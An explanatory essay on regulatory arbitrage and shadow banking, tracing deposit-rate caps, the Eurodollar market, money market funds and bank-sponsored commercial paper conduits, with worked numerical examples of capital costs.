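# Regulatory Arbitrage and the Migration of Risk into Shadow Banking

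## What banks do, which rules bind them and what regulatory arbitrage is

Regulatory arbitrage means changing the legal form or location of an activity to escape a rule while keeping its economic substance much the same. The term comes from finance. Banks face heavier rules than most firms, and since the 1930s successive funds, lenders and contracts have emerged that do much of what a bank does without legally being banks. Economists call this shadow banking, which is bank-like lending outside bank regulation, funded by short-term debt that creditors can withdraw at little notice. Official bodies now use the wider term non-bank financial intermediation. Rules on advanced artificial intelligence have begun to draw similar lines based on chip performance, the amount of computation used to train a model and the size of the developer.

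The subject matters because trouble at other financial firms can do as much damage as trouble at banks. Duffie (2012), in *Drawing Boundaries Around and Through the Banking System*, notes that some of the gravest moments of the 2007–2009 financial crisis came at large firms not regulated as banks, including the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG.

### Deposits on demand, loans for years

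A bank takes deposits that customers may withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years, a practice known as maturity transformation. A very small bank might look like this:

| What the bank owns | $ | Where the money came from | $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and central bank reserves | 10 | Deposits, payable on demand | 92 |
| Loans, repayable over years | 90 | Shareholders' equity | 8 |
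| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Equity takes losses first. If borrowers default on $5 of loans, equity falls to $3 and depositors lose nothing.

On an ordinary day, depositors withdraw a few dollars and deposit a few, so $10 of cash is plenty. If they ask for $50 in one morning, the bank pays out its $10 and must raise another $40 by selling loans. Diamond (2007) explains in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* that a bank cannot sell loans quickly at a high price. If buyers offer 80 cents on the dollar, the bank must sell $50 of loans to raise $40, and the $10 loss wipes out its $8 of equity. The remaining depositors hold $42 of claims on $40 of loans. If all depositors had asked for their money, the bank could have paid out only $82, and the last $10 of claims would have gone unpaid.

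So whether it makes sense for a depositor to run depends on whether they expect others to run. Diamond and Dybvig (2000), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, a reprint of their 1983 article, show formally that a deposit contract has more than one equilibrium, and that a run is one of them. In their model, a run can happen even if the bank has no bad loans. Duffie notes that in practice fear of losses usually triggers a run, and that the losses are most often on property lending. Any firm that funds hard-to-sell assets with debt it may have to repay at short notice faces the same risk, whether or not it has a banking licence.

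### The safety net and its conditions

Banks run the systems through which people and firms pay each other, and their deposits are a large part of the money supply, so governments give them a safety net. Deposit insurance guarantees savers' money up to a limit ($250,000 an account in the United States), which removes their reason to rush to withdraw it. The central bank is prepared to lend against good loans, so the bank above could borrow its $40 and keep its $50 of loans. Many creditors also expect that in a bad enough crisis the state would do more than it has promised.

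But insured depositors have little reason to watch what their bank does, and a bank has more reason to make risky loans if it knows they will not start a run, as Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* explains. Economists call this moral hazard. Duffie cites a study of German banks by Dam and Koetter, who found that banks took more risk as expectations of a bailout rose.

A capital requirement sets the minimum share of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, that shareholders' money must fund. The bank can lend this capital out like its other funds rather than holding it in reserve. Liquidity rules require the bank to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to get through a spell of withdrawals. Supervisors inspect the bank's books and can order changes.

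The regulatory perimeter is the line legislators draw between the firms or activities that a rule covers and those it does not. In principle, a bank's benefits and obligations both stop at this line, but in 2008 some firms and funds outside it received public support without having carried the obligations. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent to AIG and to securities dealers, and the US Treasury guaranteed money market funds, which hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw daily. Congress has since barred the Federal Reserve from rescuing individual non-bank firms, though it may still lend through programmes open to a broad set of borrowers.

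### What a capital requirement costs

Suppose shareholders require a return of 10% a year and lenders to the bank accept 4%. A $100 loan funded entirely with debt costs the bank $4 a year. Under an 8% capital requirement, $8 must come from shareholders. The bank then pays $0.80 for the equity and $3.68 for the $92 of debt, or $4.48 in total. The rule adds $0.48, which is $8 times the six-percentage-point gap between the two rates.

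On $10 billion of loans that is $48 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of legal work. If the rules give a $100 loan a risk weight of 50%, the bank needs only $4 of equity and the extra cost falls to 24 cents. Lenders outside the perimeter usually need some equity too. If such a lender's creditors insist on $3, its advantage over a bank that must hold $8 is 30 cents.

A well-known objection to this calculation goes back to a 1958 article by Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller. Equity is expensive because it bears risk, and each dollar of equity bears less risk when there is more of it. If the bank doubles its equity to $16 and shareholders still want 10%, its funding cost rises from $4.48 to $4.96. But the loans are no riskier than before, so investors as a group should still want $4.48. Lenders take 4% on $84, or $3.36, which leaves $1.12 for shareholders, a return of 7% on their $16.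 If they accept 7% instead of 10%, the extra equity adds nothing to the bank's funding cost.

The theorem assumes no taxes or subsidies, but banks pay taxes and receive subsidies. Most tax systems let a firm deduct interest but not dividends, so at a 25% tax rate, replacing $8 of debt with equity loses a deduction worth 8 cents a year. The safety net also makes some bank debt cheaper than the bank's own risks would justify. Duffie reports an estimate by the treasurer of Goldman Sachs that three-year deposits cost the firm about two percentage points a year less than three-year bonds. If that gap applied to the whole $8, giving it up would cost another 16 cents a year. On these very rough numbers, the bank would still bear about half of the 48 cents. Much of that is not a cost to society, since the tax authority and the deposit insurer gain roughly what the shareholders lose, but a banker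 deciding where to book a loan has no reason to take this into account.

The incentive also persists after firms act on it. In ordinary arbitrage, traders buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive until the prices converge. Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that a gap caused by regulation stays open. In his example, an institution pays $101 to hold a $100 share, including a 1% capital charge, but $100.50 to hold an equivalent derivative (a contract whose value follows the share), because its capital charge is half as large. Only a change in the rule can remove the 50-cent difference.

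### Arbitrage, evasion and invention

Partnoy's original 1997 definition of regulatory arbitrage covered financial transactions designed specifically to save costs or make profits from differences between rules. Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Texas Law Review, 2010) widened it to any deal whose structure the parties manipulate to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its regulatory treatment.

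Such gaps have several sources. Two sets of rules may classify the same transaction differently. For example, banks issued "trust preferred" securities, which tax authorities treated as debt and bank regulators treated as capital. A single set of rules may also treat two transactions with identical cash flows differently. When Fleischer wrote, a foreign investor in American shares faced a 30% withholding tax on dividends, but could avoid it with a swap, a contract under which an investment bank paid the investor whatever the shares would have earned. A change in the law can also create a gap between deals made before and after it.

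The substitute is rarely perfect. The swap, for example, carries a fee, gives the investor no vote and exposes them to the bank's default. Arbitrage is worthwhile only when the regulatory saving outweighs such drawbacks, so a mildly burdensome rule can stand for years without anyone trying to avoid it.

Evasion breaks the rule and depends on concealment or a false statement. The difference between evasion and arbitrage is less clear in practice than in theory. Fleischer describes the backdating of stock options in the late 1990s. A board approves an executive's options in March, when the share price is $150, but dates the paperwork to January, when it was $100. The company then reports the options as having no built-in gain, though each is already $50 in profit. Fleischer supposes that in-house lawyers thought this was legitimate planning, but prosecutors indicted several companies and executives.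 Partnoy objects to Fleischer calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal". He wants scholars to ask what the people involved intended and whether they reasonably believed their deal deserved the lighter treatment. He also accepts that getting around an inefficient rule can do some good.

Regulatory arbitrage is hard to separate from innovation that would have happened anyway. Exchange-traded funds, whose shares investors can trade throughout the day, developed alongside mutual funds, which must price their shares at the day's end. Partnoy attributes their rise partly to the cost of mutual fund rules, but it is difficult to tell how much of it those rules caused. Demand for safe short-term assets could also explain some of the growth of shadow banking. Duffie reports an estimate by the economist Zoltan Pozsar that between 2003 and 2008 institutional investors wanted at least $1.5 trillion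 more in short-term, government-guaranteed instruments than existed. Deposit insurance that stops at $250,000 does almost nothing for a company with $500 million in cash, so such a company would have looked for something safer than a bank deposit whatever the capital rules required of banks.

Comparing firms that a rule constrains with firms that it does not can distinguish regulatory arbitrage from a general demand for safe assets. Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz made this comparison for trust-preferred securities. Partnoy reports that they found more arbitrage among banks constrained by the capital requirement than among banks with capital to spare. A general demand for safe assets would not produce that pattern by itself.

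### The boundary problem

During the crisis, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that a binding rule penalises firms inside the regulatory perimeter relative to those just outside, and so drives business outside it. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a 2009 report he wrote with colleagues, even suggests that a rule may be ineffective if regulated firms are not looking for ways round it.

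The 2009 report describes this process as a cycle. Binding rules lower the return on capital at regulated firms. Customers find better terms at unregulated firms, and regulated firms open affiliates outside the rules to keep the business. In a panic, the flow reverses as creditors of unprotected firms rush to protected ones, and the firms they leave must sell assets at whatever price they can get.

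Britain went through this in the early 1970s. "Fringe banks" outside the official controls financed much of the property boom with money from wholesale markets, and when property prices collapsed in autumn 1973, the fringe banks fell too. The Bank of England organised a rescue, known as the "Lifeboat", for the better ones. The state had found that it could not let them fail, so it extended the regulatory perimeter to all banks in the Banking Act of 1979. According to the report, the constraints that had pushed property lending to the fringe were only partly regulatory.

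Goodhart and his co-authors reject abolishing the boundary between regulated and unregulated firms, whether by regulating nobody or by controlling everything. They would rather draw it where customers do not easily switch sides, and have rules constrain firms mainly in booms. They would supervise firms whose failure would wreck an important market, and let any firm leave supervision by shrinking. They concede that firms tend to cluster just below a size limit. Regulators sometimes welcome migration. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, the London office development, British regulators were relieved that the loans were not on British banks' books. Economists have since formally modelled when a stricter rule is worth having even though some activity moves beyond its reach.

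Goodhart and Lastra (2010), in *Border problems*, describe another porous border, between states with different laws. For instance, a cap on mortgages relative to house values fails if borrowers can borrow from abroad. Common international standards narrow such gaps, but *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* gives two reasons why some will remain. Credit booms come at different times in different countries, so a requirement that rises in booms will differ between countries even when the principle is the same. And national taxpayers pay for rescues, so finance ministries want to keep control of their own rules.

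### How much finance lies outside the banks

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, publishes the standard figures each year. Its *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) covers economies that produce over 90% of world output. At the end of 2024, non-bank institutions held $256.8 trillion, or 51.0% of the world's financial assets, while banks held 38.0%. The report's narrow measure comes to $76.3 trillion, or 15.4%.

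The two measures differ mostly in what they count. The broad measure includes every financial institution that is not a bank, a central bank or a public financial institution. It counts pension funds in full, although their members cannot withdraw money on demand as depositors can. It also counts funds that own only shares and make no loans. In 2024 the assets of equity funds grew by 22.4%, and rising share prices accounted for over 85% of the increase. Such growth raises the non-bank share of finance even when no loans move out of banks.

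The narrow measure includes only entities that help provide credit and that national authorities judge to carry bank-like risks, such as those from heavy borrowing or from funding long-term or hard-to-sell assets with money that can be withdrawn quickly. Funds vulnerable to runs, including money market and bond funds, account for $58.1 trillion, about three-quarters of the total. Most of the rest is in securities dealers, finance companies and securitisation vehicles, which hold pools of loans and sell claims on them. Even this total probably overstates the danger, because the authorities classify each entity as if it had no safeguards against a run.

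Neither number measures regulatory arbitrage, and the narrow one can miss it. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, mostly fall outside the Financial Stability Board's narrow measure of bank-like risk because many do not let investors withdraw on demand and they do not rely on short-term wholesale funding. A loan that moves from a bank to a fund outside this measure also moves outside bank regulation, but adds nothing to the narrow total.

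## Deposit-rate ceilings, the Eurodollar market and the first money market funds

The Banking Act of 1933, or Glass-Steagall Act, barred American banks from paying interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time. It also required the Federal Reserve to cap the rates banks could pay on savings accounts and on time deposits, which customers leave for a fixed term. The Federal Reserve issued the caps that September as Regulation Q. The caps first applied only to Federal Reserve member banks, but by early 1936 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had imposed matching caps on the other banks it insured.

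Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) traces the caps to a theory, influential at the time, that banks had helped bring on the Depression by competing too hard for deposits. According to this theory, banks that paid more interest bought riskier assets to cover it. The new deposit insurance added to the worry that banks would take too much risk. The ban on demand-deposit interest was also meant to discourage small-town banks from keeping spare cash with big New York banks, because Senator Carter Glass complained that the money ended up in "the maelstrom of stock gambling". Historians have since doubted the theory. Laws against branching had left most banks undiversified, and many had never joined the Federal Reserve System, so they could not borrow from it in an emergency.

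For thirty years the caps hardly mattered. In 1936 Treasury bills (short-term government debt) generally paid under 0.25%, while banks could pay up to 2.5% on savings. In 1955 bills paid 1.75% and the savings cap was still 2.5%. By 1966 the Treasury was paying nearly 5%.

The Federal Reserve raised the caps as rates climbed, and in late 1965 it raised them enough for large banks to draw deposits away from savings banks and savings and loan associations. These institutions, known as thrifts, were not subject to the caps. They took in household savings and lent mostly on homes, and mortgage credit became scarce in 1966. That September Congress extended the caps to insured thrifts, but set theirs slightly above the banks' so that money would keep flowing into housing.

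### A saver in December 1978

Once market rates rose above the caps, banks competed for deposits by giving away toasters and umbrellas and by providing cheque-writing and other services below cost. Because large depositors could easily take their money elsewhere, regulators removed the caps on certificates of deposit (time deposits with a written certificate) of $100,000 or more, for short terms in 1970 and for longer ones in 1973.

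Small savers had fewer choices. From 1969 the smallest Treasury bill an investor could buy was $10,000. The economist Edward Kane, in *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil* (1977), lists the higher minimum among the measures the authorities needed to keep the caps from leaking. A saver with $5,000 in December 1978 faced these options:

| Option | Smallest purchase | Annual rate | Interest on $5,000 over a year |
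|---|---|---|---|
| Savings account at a thrift | A few dollars | 5.25% (the cap) | $262.50 |
| Treasury bill | $10,000 | Market rate | Out of reach |
| Money market fund | Usually $500 to $5,000 | 9.96% | $498.00 |

The fund's rate is Cook and Duffield's estimate, in *Money Market Mutual Funds* (1979), of the expected return on the five largest funds after expenses. The rate was not guaranteed, and because the funds' holdings matured in 50 days on average, it would soon have followed the market up or down. Savers also gave up deposit insurance. In return, they could expect about $235 more a year on $5,000.

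A saver with $10,000 could buy a Treasury bill or, from June 1978, a six-month bank or thrift certificate whose maximum rate was tied to the bill rate. The deposit-rate caps therefore hurt savers with less than $10,000 the most.

### Dollars in London

Large companies could meet any minimum purchase, but until 1970 the caps on deposit rates covered even the largest certificates of deposit. When market rates rose above the caps in the late 1960s, big American banks raised money abroad in the Eurodollar market, which had existed for more than a decade.

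A Eurodollar is a dollar deposit at a bank outside the United States; "Euro" here means offshore (Braun 2020). Catherine Schenk, in *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London* (1998), traces the innovation to Midland Bank, a large British commercial bank, in mid-1955. The Bank of England had raised interest rates to fight inflation, and depositors were leaving accounts that paid a little over 2% for British Treasury bills that paid more than 4%. Midland could not raise its deposit rates to compete because a cartel agreement among British banks restricted competition for domestic deposits.

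According to Popula, an online magazine drawing on Schenk's research, Midland could borrow dollars for 30 days at 1⅞% a year, while borrowing from the Bank of England cost 4½%. To turn the dollars into usable funding, a bank in Midland's position would sell them for pounds and agree on the same day to buy them back in 30 days at a fixed price. This forward contract protected the bank against a fall in the pound. The trade was cheaper than borrowing from the Bank of England as long as the forward contract cost less than 2⅝% a year, the gap between the two rates.

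So the first well-documented Eurodollar deal got round a British cartel, with American ceilings at most in the background. American banks later used the same market to escape Regulation Q. With illustrative numbers, the booking went like this:

1. A company holds a $10 million certificate of deposit at a New York bank. The cap is 6% and the market rate is 8%, so the company does not renew it.
2. The company deposits the $10 million at the bank's London branch instead. Regulation Q does not cover deposits payable only outside the United States, so the branch can pay 8%.
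3. The London branch lends the $10 million to its head office in New York.
4. The head office records a debt to its own branch. This debt does not count as a deposit, so the head office owes no reserves on it either.

The bank ends up with the same $10 million from the same customer and pays the market rate for it. Only the deposit's legal location has changed, since even the payments run through accounts at banks in the United States.

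Required reserves are the share of deposits that a bank must keep as cash or at the Federal Reserve, which paid no interest on them at the time. In 1969 the Federal Reserve imposed a 10% reserve requirement on banks' borrowing from their foreign branches above the level of that May. A bank that borrowed another $100 at 8% could then use only $90 of it, which raised the effective interest rate to 8.9%. Borrowing through London became more expensive but remained possible. In 1970 regulators removed the interest-rate cap on large short-term certificates of deposit, which eliminated much of the reason to borrow through London.

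Regulation Q explains little of how the Eurodollar market began. Schenk attributes the market's emergence in 1955 to a combination of high interest rates, self-regulation by British banks and changes in access to the forward exchange market. *Banking and Eurodollars in Italy in the 1950s* (2022) finds that the market also originated in Italy, where banks built up dollar deposits from non-residents because these carried no reserve requirement.

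*Unintentionally Co-creating the International Financial System* notes that two Soviet-owned banks, Moscow Narodny Bank in London and the Banque Commerciale pour l'Europe du Nord in Paris, reportedly placed the first Eurodollar deposits. The usual explanation is that, during the Cold War, Moscow feared the United States might freeze dollars it held in New York. This does not explain why a British bank wanted to borrow them.

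Trade finance gave London's banks another use for dollars. In the sterling crisis of 1957 the British government restricted the use of sterling credit for trade between other countries, and London banks kept their customers in that trade by lending them dollars instead. The restriction helped the market grow, but Midland's deal had come two years earlier. Much of Latin America's trade was already conducted in dollars, so the Bank of London and South America had a commercial reason to seek them.

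Regulation Q mattered more in the late 1960s, when American banks were losing large certificates of deposit. But the Eurodollar market kept growing after the caps on those certificates ended, and by 1980 it exceeded $900 billion. American reserve requirements still gave London an advantage in those years, and oil exporters had large dollar surpluses to deposit. Regulation Q seems to explain much of the growth in the late 1960s but little of the market's eventual size.

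### The money market fund

In 1969 Bruce Bent and Henry Brown, partners in a financial consulting business, noticed that short-term investments paid 8% or 9% while savings accounts paid 5%, according to Time's *Two Guys and an Idea Worth Millions*. They registered the Reserve Fund in 1971 to pool sums that were individually too small for such investments, and it opened to the public in 1972.

If 100 people each put $1,000 into such a fund, it could buy a $100,000 certificate of deposit from a bank, which had no rate cap after 1973. The bank could not legally pay each saver a market rate, but it could pay one to the fund, which took a fee and passed on the rest of the interest. The savers held shares in a mutual fund, which the Securities and Exchange Commission regulated. These shares were not legally deposits, so rate caps, reserve requirements and deposit insurance did not apply to them.

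Most money market funds let investors write cheques of $500 or more, and many kept the share price at exactly $1. The market value of a fund's holdings moves with interest rates, so some funds kept the price stable by valuing each holding at its purchase price plus the interest earned so far. The Securities and Exchange Commission objected, and in 1978 most of the funds in the dispute agreed to a compromise under which they would value longer-dated holdings at market prices, keep average maturities to 120 days or less, and round the share price to the nearest cent.

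Under rounding, a fund whose assets are worth 99.6 cents a share still pays $1 for each share redeemed. If the fund has 100 shares and investors redeem 50, they take out $50.00 and leave $49.60 behind. The remaining shares are worth 99.2 cents each, which rounds to 99 cents. Investors who redeem early lose nothing, so each has a reason to leave first. That weakness later contributed to runs on money market funds, but in the 1970s investors wanted the stable price. Cook and Duffield report that one bank trust department withdrew $44 million from a fund because it considered even the rounding compromise too loose.

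Figures from FRED's *Money Market Funds; Total Financial Assets, Level*, a Federal Reserve data series, show how suddenly the funds took off:

| End of year | Assets, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 1974 | 2.4 |
| 1975 | 3.6 |
| 1976 | 3.4 |
| 1977 | 3.9 |
| 1978 | 10.8 |
| 1979 | 45.2 |
| 1980 | 76.4 |
| 1981 | 186.3 |
| 1982 | 219.9 |

The timing of money market funds' growth suggests that the caps contributed to it. According to Cook and Duffield, the funds grew by about $0.5 billion a month when their expected yield was one to two percentage points above the savings cap. In early 1979, after the gap had widened much further, they grew by over $2 billion a month.

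But Cook and Duffield also found considerable demand for the funds that the caps could not explain. Institutions held 54% of fund shares at the end of 1978, and most of them could already buy Treasury bills or certificates directly. Bank trust departments, which manage money for families and pension plans, were the largest institutional users. They could run their own short-term investment pools, but this made sense only on a large scale. Only three of about 1,500 national bank trust departments with under $100 million in assets had such a pool, compared with 31 of the 48 with more than $1 billion. For the smaller departments, a money market fund was the cheaper way to invest.

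Individual investors are harder to classify. Their average account held $11,905, enough to buy a Treasury bill, though a few large accounts could have raised that average considerably. Fund assets also barely shrank in 1976 and early 1977, when expected fund yields were well below the savings cap, so some investors evidently valued the funds for more than the rate. Cook and Duffield suggest that computers may explain why money market funds arrived decades after stock and bond mutual funds. Investors constantly move money in and out of money market funds, and the record-keeping may have cost too much before the late 1960s.

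### The savings institutions and the end of the caps

Thrifts lost deposits whenever market rates rose far above the caps, but removing the caps would have hurt them too. Suppose a thrift holds $100 of old mortgages paying 7%. If it pays depositors 5.25%, it earns $1.75 a year before expenses. If it has to pay 10%, it loses $3 a year until the mortgages are repaid. If it keeps paying 5.25% and depositors leave, it has to sell the mortgages at a loss because new ones pay more. Money market funds made this existing problem more urgent. Kane's *Reregulation, Savings and Loan Diversification and the Flow of Housing Finance* (1981) traces how inflation had eroded the value of savings and loan associations' mortgages since 1965.

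Besides hurting thrifts, the ceilings exposed home buyers and small businesses to repeated credit squeezes and left small savers earning less per dollar than wealthier ones. Statistical studies cited in Kane's 1977 paper suggested that subsidising thrift mortgages at small savers' expense had almost no long-run effect on the housing stock.

Small banks, thrifts, estate agents and builders mostly opposed repealing the deposit-rate caps. Federal Reserve History credits the caps' unfairness to small savers with breaking the deadlock. In 1980 Congress passed the Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act, which scheduled the caps on savings and time deposits to end by 1986. The act also let households nationwide earn interest on accounts that worked like cheque accounts. Savings banks in New England had pioneered these accounts to get round the 1933 ban on such interest.

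Money market funds kept growing while the caps slowly rose. Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker (1981) told a House subcommittee that the funds had doubled from $60 billion to $120 billion since the 1980 act. He said that most of the money returned to banks and large companies when the funds invested it, but that small banks and thrifts lost deposits, which hurt the local borrowers who depended on them.

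Volcker argued against putting the funds under the same restrictions as banks. He said investors would look for another way around the restrictions, and the subcommittee would soon be holding hearings about some new instrument. He asked instead for reserve requirements on fund shares that people used like chequing accounts. There was little evidence of such use, since the average fund share turned over only about three times a year, but he expected the practice to grow as brokers linked funds to credit cards. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

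In 1982 Congress loosened the rules on banks and thrifts. The Garn-St Germain Act created an insured account on which they could immediately pay market rates, and gave thrifts more freedom to invest outside mortgages. Money market fund assets fell 24%, from $235.2 billion in September 1982 to $179.5 billion at the end of 1983. Some of the investors who left had probably used the funds mainly because of the caps on deposit rates, though market rates had also fallen from their peak. Most of the money stayed, and by the end of 1984 assets were back to $233.6 billion.

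The remaining caps on savings and time deposits expired in 1986, and the Federal Reserve (1986) amended its rules accordingly that March. The ban on demand-deposit interest, which by then mattered only to businesses, lasted until 2011. Congress has since similarly barred issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a value of one dollar, from paying interest.

Carlson and Wheelock (2016) found that once deregulation let banks switch more easily between sources of funding, the Federal Reserve had to buy or sell more securities to move the rate at which banks lend to each other. Each change in that rate also had a larger effect on other market rates.

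### Kane's regulatory dialectic and Miller on innovation

Kane described the history of the deposit caps as a recurring cycle, which he called the regulatory dialectic. Authorities impose a rule, firms and customers find ways round it, and the authorities write a new rule, which the market adapts to again. His 1977 paper gives several examples. Regulators restricted the gifts banks could offer savers and stopped households from lending in the overnight market between banks. In 1974, under threat of legislation, companies that wanted to sell floating-rate notes to small investors agreed to make holders wait longer before they could first cash them in. In 1976, regulators proposed barring banks from paying above-cap rates on pooled savings. Kane expected this to hurt the banks far more than the customers of money market funds.

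Kane argues that regulators usually lag behind firms. People at private firms gain directly from finding a loophole, and knowledge of a good one spreads, while civil servants have almost no personal stake in closing it. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, adds that rapid change widens the gap because firms respond to it faster than regulators do. He later applied the idea to shadow banking, which he calls "a moving target" because the sector's membership depends on where the law's boundaries currently lie.

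The cycle describes the 1970s well but is loose enough to fit almost any sequence of rules and responses. It also gives little indication of how much activity will move. Kane expected that money market funds might double or triple from their $3.7 billion in 1975, but by 1982 they had grown about sixtyfold. He also thought that the new institutions would depend on the caps to survive in the long term and would lobby to keep them. Cook and Duffield correctly predicted in 1979 that the funds would outlive Regulation Q, and funds held $8.2 trillion at the end of 2025.

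In *Financial Innovation*, Merton Miller (1986) argues that regulations and taxes had been the main impulses behind successful financial innovation over the previous twenty years. Zero-coupon bonds, which pay no interest until they mature, are a standard tax example. At an interest rate of 10%, a bond that pays $100 in ten years sells today for $38.55. Interest of $3.86 builds up in the first year, but before 1982 American tax rules let the issuer deduct a tenth of the ten-year total, or $6.14, which deferred some of its tax.

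The Eurodollar market supports Miller's claim better than it supports the simpler explanation based on Regulation Q, because most of the competing explanations for the market's origin also involve rules, including a British deposit cartel, Italian reserve requirements and sterling controls. The evidence from money market funds is more mixed. The caps on deposit rates created the opportunity for Bent and Brown, but cheap computing and the economies of pooling also helped make the funds workable, and those advantages remained after Congress removed the caps.

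## Bank capital rules, commercial paper conduits and structured investment vehicles

Capital rules limited how much banks could lend for each dollar of shareholders' funds. Under the Basel Accord of 1988, an agreement among bank supervisors from the main industrial countries, a bank needed capital equal to at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. An ordinary company loan on the bank's balance sheet counted in full toward that total. A promise to supply cash to another entity that held the loan could count for much less, and one common type of promise did not count at all.

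Banks exploited that difference through conduits, which are separate legal vehicles that buy assets and pay for them with asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP), short-term debt secured on those assets. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) reports that ABCP outstanding doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. ABCP was then the largest money-market instrument in the United States, ahead of Treasury bills at about $940 billion.

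### How a conduit worked

With illustrative numbers, a typical conduit ran like this:

1. A bank sets up the conduit as a separate company with almost no capital of its own. The bank manages it and is known as its sponsor.
2. The conduit buys $1 billion of loans that mature in three to five years. The seller may be the bank, one of its corporate customers or another lender.
3. The conduit pays by selling $1 billion of ABCP due within 30 days, mainly to money market funds. When the paper falls due, the conduit sells new paper to repay the old.
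4. The bank promises to buy the loans at face value if the conduit cannot sell new paper.
5. Interest on the loans covers the interest on the paper, and the bank takes most of what is left as fees or profit.

Suppose the market value of the loans falls to $900 million. Investors decline to buy new paper, so the bank has to buy the loans for $1 billion. The investors are repaid in full and the bank loses $100 million, the same amount it would have lost if it had held the loans from the start.

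The sponsor's guarantee also made the commercial paper saleable to money market funds. These funds could legally hold only highly rated debt, and the guarantee was one of the conditions for a top rating.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Sponsors used four kinds of guarantee, which left investors with different amounts of risk. The figures below are from Acharya and colleagues. The last column gives the share of commercial paper outstanding in July 2007 that was issued by conduits that had defaulted by the end of 2008.

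| Guarantee | Who loses if the assets fail | Share of ABCP, January 2007 | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit: the sponsor repays investors whatever has happened to the assets | The sponsor | 13% | 0% |
| Full liquidity: the sponsor repays investors unless the assets are already in default | In practice, the sponsor | 61% | 0% |
| Extendible notes: as above, but the conduit may delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | The sponsor, or investors if the assets default during the delay | 19% | 7.4% |
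| Structured investment vehicle (SIV): the sponsor covers only part of the debt | Junior noteholders first, then other creditors without cover | 7% | 16.6% |

Legally, a full liquidity guarantee covered only the risk that the conduit would run short of cash. Investors would bear the loss if the assets defaulted before the paper matured, but the contracts defined default so that this loss would almost never reach them. Rated assets usually counted as in default when they fell below investment grade, and unrated ones when the share of late payers passed a set level. Both tend to happen slowly and with warning, while half of the outstanding paper fell due within 28 days. Investors could therefore take repayment as their paper matured, while the guarantee was still in force.

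An SIV bought highly rated securities and funded them partly with notes that had longer maturities than commercial paper. The sponsor guaranteed about 25% of an SIV's liabilities, according to a working version of Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2010). For the rest, the SIV relied on being able to sell assets. SIVs were larger than their 7% share of ABCP suggests, because they also had about $400 billion of longer-term notes outstanding.

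### Capital for $1 billion of loans

To set capital for a promise, regulators multiplied the amount promised by a conversion factor, then by the risk weight of the assets and finally by 8%. Ordinary company loans had a risk weight of 100%. American rules therefore gave these results for $1 billion of them:

| The bank's position | Conversion factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the loans itself | – | $80 million |
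| Gives a full credit guarantee | 100% | $80 million |
| Gives a liquidity guarantee for more than a year | 50% | $40 million |
| Gives a liquidity guarantee for a year or less, before September 2004 | 0% | $0 |
| The same guarantee under the 2004 rule | 10% | $8 million |

A bank that wrote its guarantee for 364 days and renewed it every year thus held no capital before the 2004 rule.

Actual savings were often smaller, partly because many sponsors also covered the first losses outright, up to 5% to 10% of the assets. A bank that covered the first 10% of a $1 billion conduit held $8 million of capital against that layer and, under the 2004 rule, $7.2 million against the other $900 million, for a total of $15.2 million. Savings were also smaller on top-rated securities, which had a risk weight of only 20%. A bank needed $16 million of capital to hold $1 billion of them on its balance sheet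 and $1.6 million to back them with a short-term guarantee.

Conduits made thin profits. Deutsche Bank reported €6 million of fees on €6.3 billion of commitments, and Bank of New York Mellon reported $3 million on $3.2 billion, or about $1 million a year for each $1 billion. Acharya and colleagues assume that equity costs a bank five percentage points a year more than debt. On that assumption, a full capital charge of $80 million for each $1 billion would cost an extra $4 million a year and turn the $1 million profit into a $3 million loss. With $8 million of capital, the extra cost is $400,000 and the bank keeps $600,000. These fees come from only two banks, but even if the extra cost of equity were half what the paper assumes, a full capital charge would cost $2 million and make the conduit unprofitable.

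### Enron and the 2004 rule

The energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001, had hidden debt in off-balance-sheet vehicles built much like conduits. In response, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting standards, reviewed when a company must consolidate a vehicle, meaning include its assets and debts in the company's own accounts. The board issued an interpretation, FIN 46, in January 2003 and revised it that December. FIN 46 required whoever bore most of a vehicle's risks or received most of its rewards to consolidate it.

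The proposal would have put the loans held by many conduits back on the sponsoring bank's balance sheet. On $1 billion of loans, the capital requirement would have risen from zero to $80 million. The rating agency Moody's had already questioned, in a 2002 report, whether the proposal meant "the end of ABCP as we know it".

In October 2003 the four federal bank regulators temporarily let banks exclude consolidated conduit assets from risk-weighted assets, so consolidating a conduit in a bank's accounts did not by itself raise its capital requirement. They made the exclusion permanent in July 2004. In the final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), they reasoned that sponsors generally faced limited risk, confined to the guarantees they had given, and that the capital charge should apply to those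 guarantees.

The regulators recognised that a short-term liquidity guarantee exposed a bank to credit losses, and they proposed a conversion factor of 20%. Seven of the 13 commenters on the package called 20% too high, and six of those suggested 5% to 10%. The regulators settled on 10%. They also said that a guarantee used to buy assets more than 90 days overdue, or securities that had fallen below investment grade, would count as a credit guarantee. These conditions did little to protect the bank, since investors could leave well before an asset became that overdue or lost its investment-grade rating.

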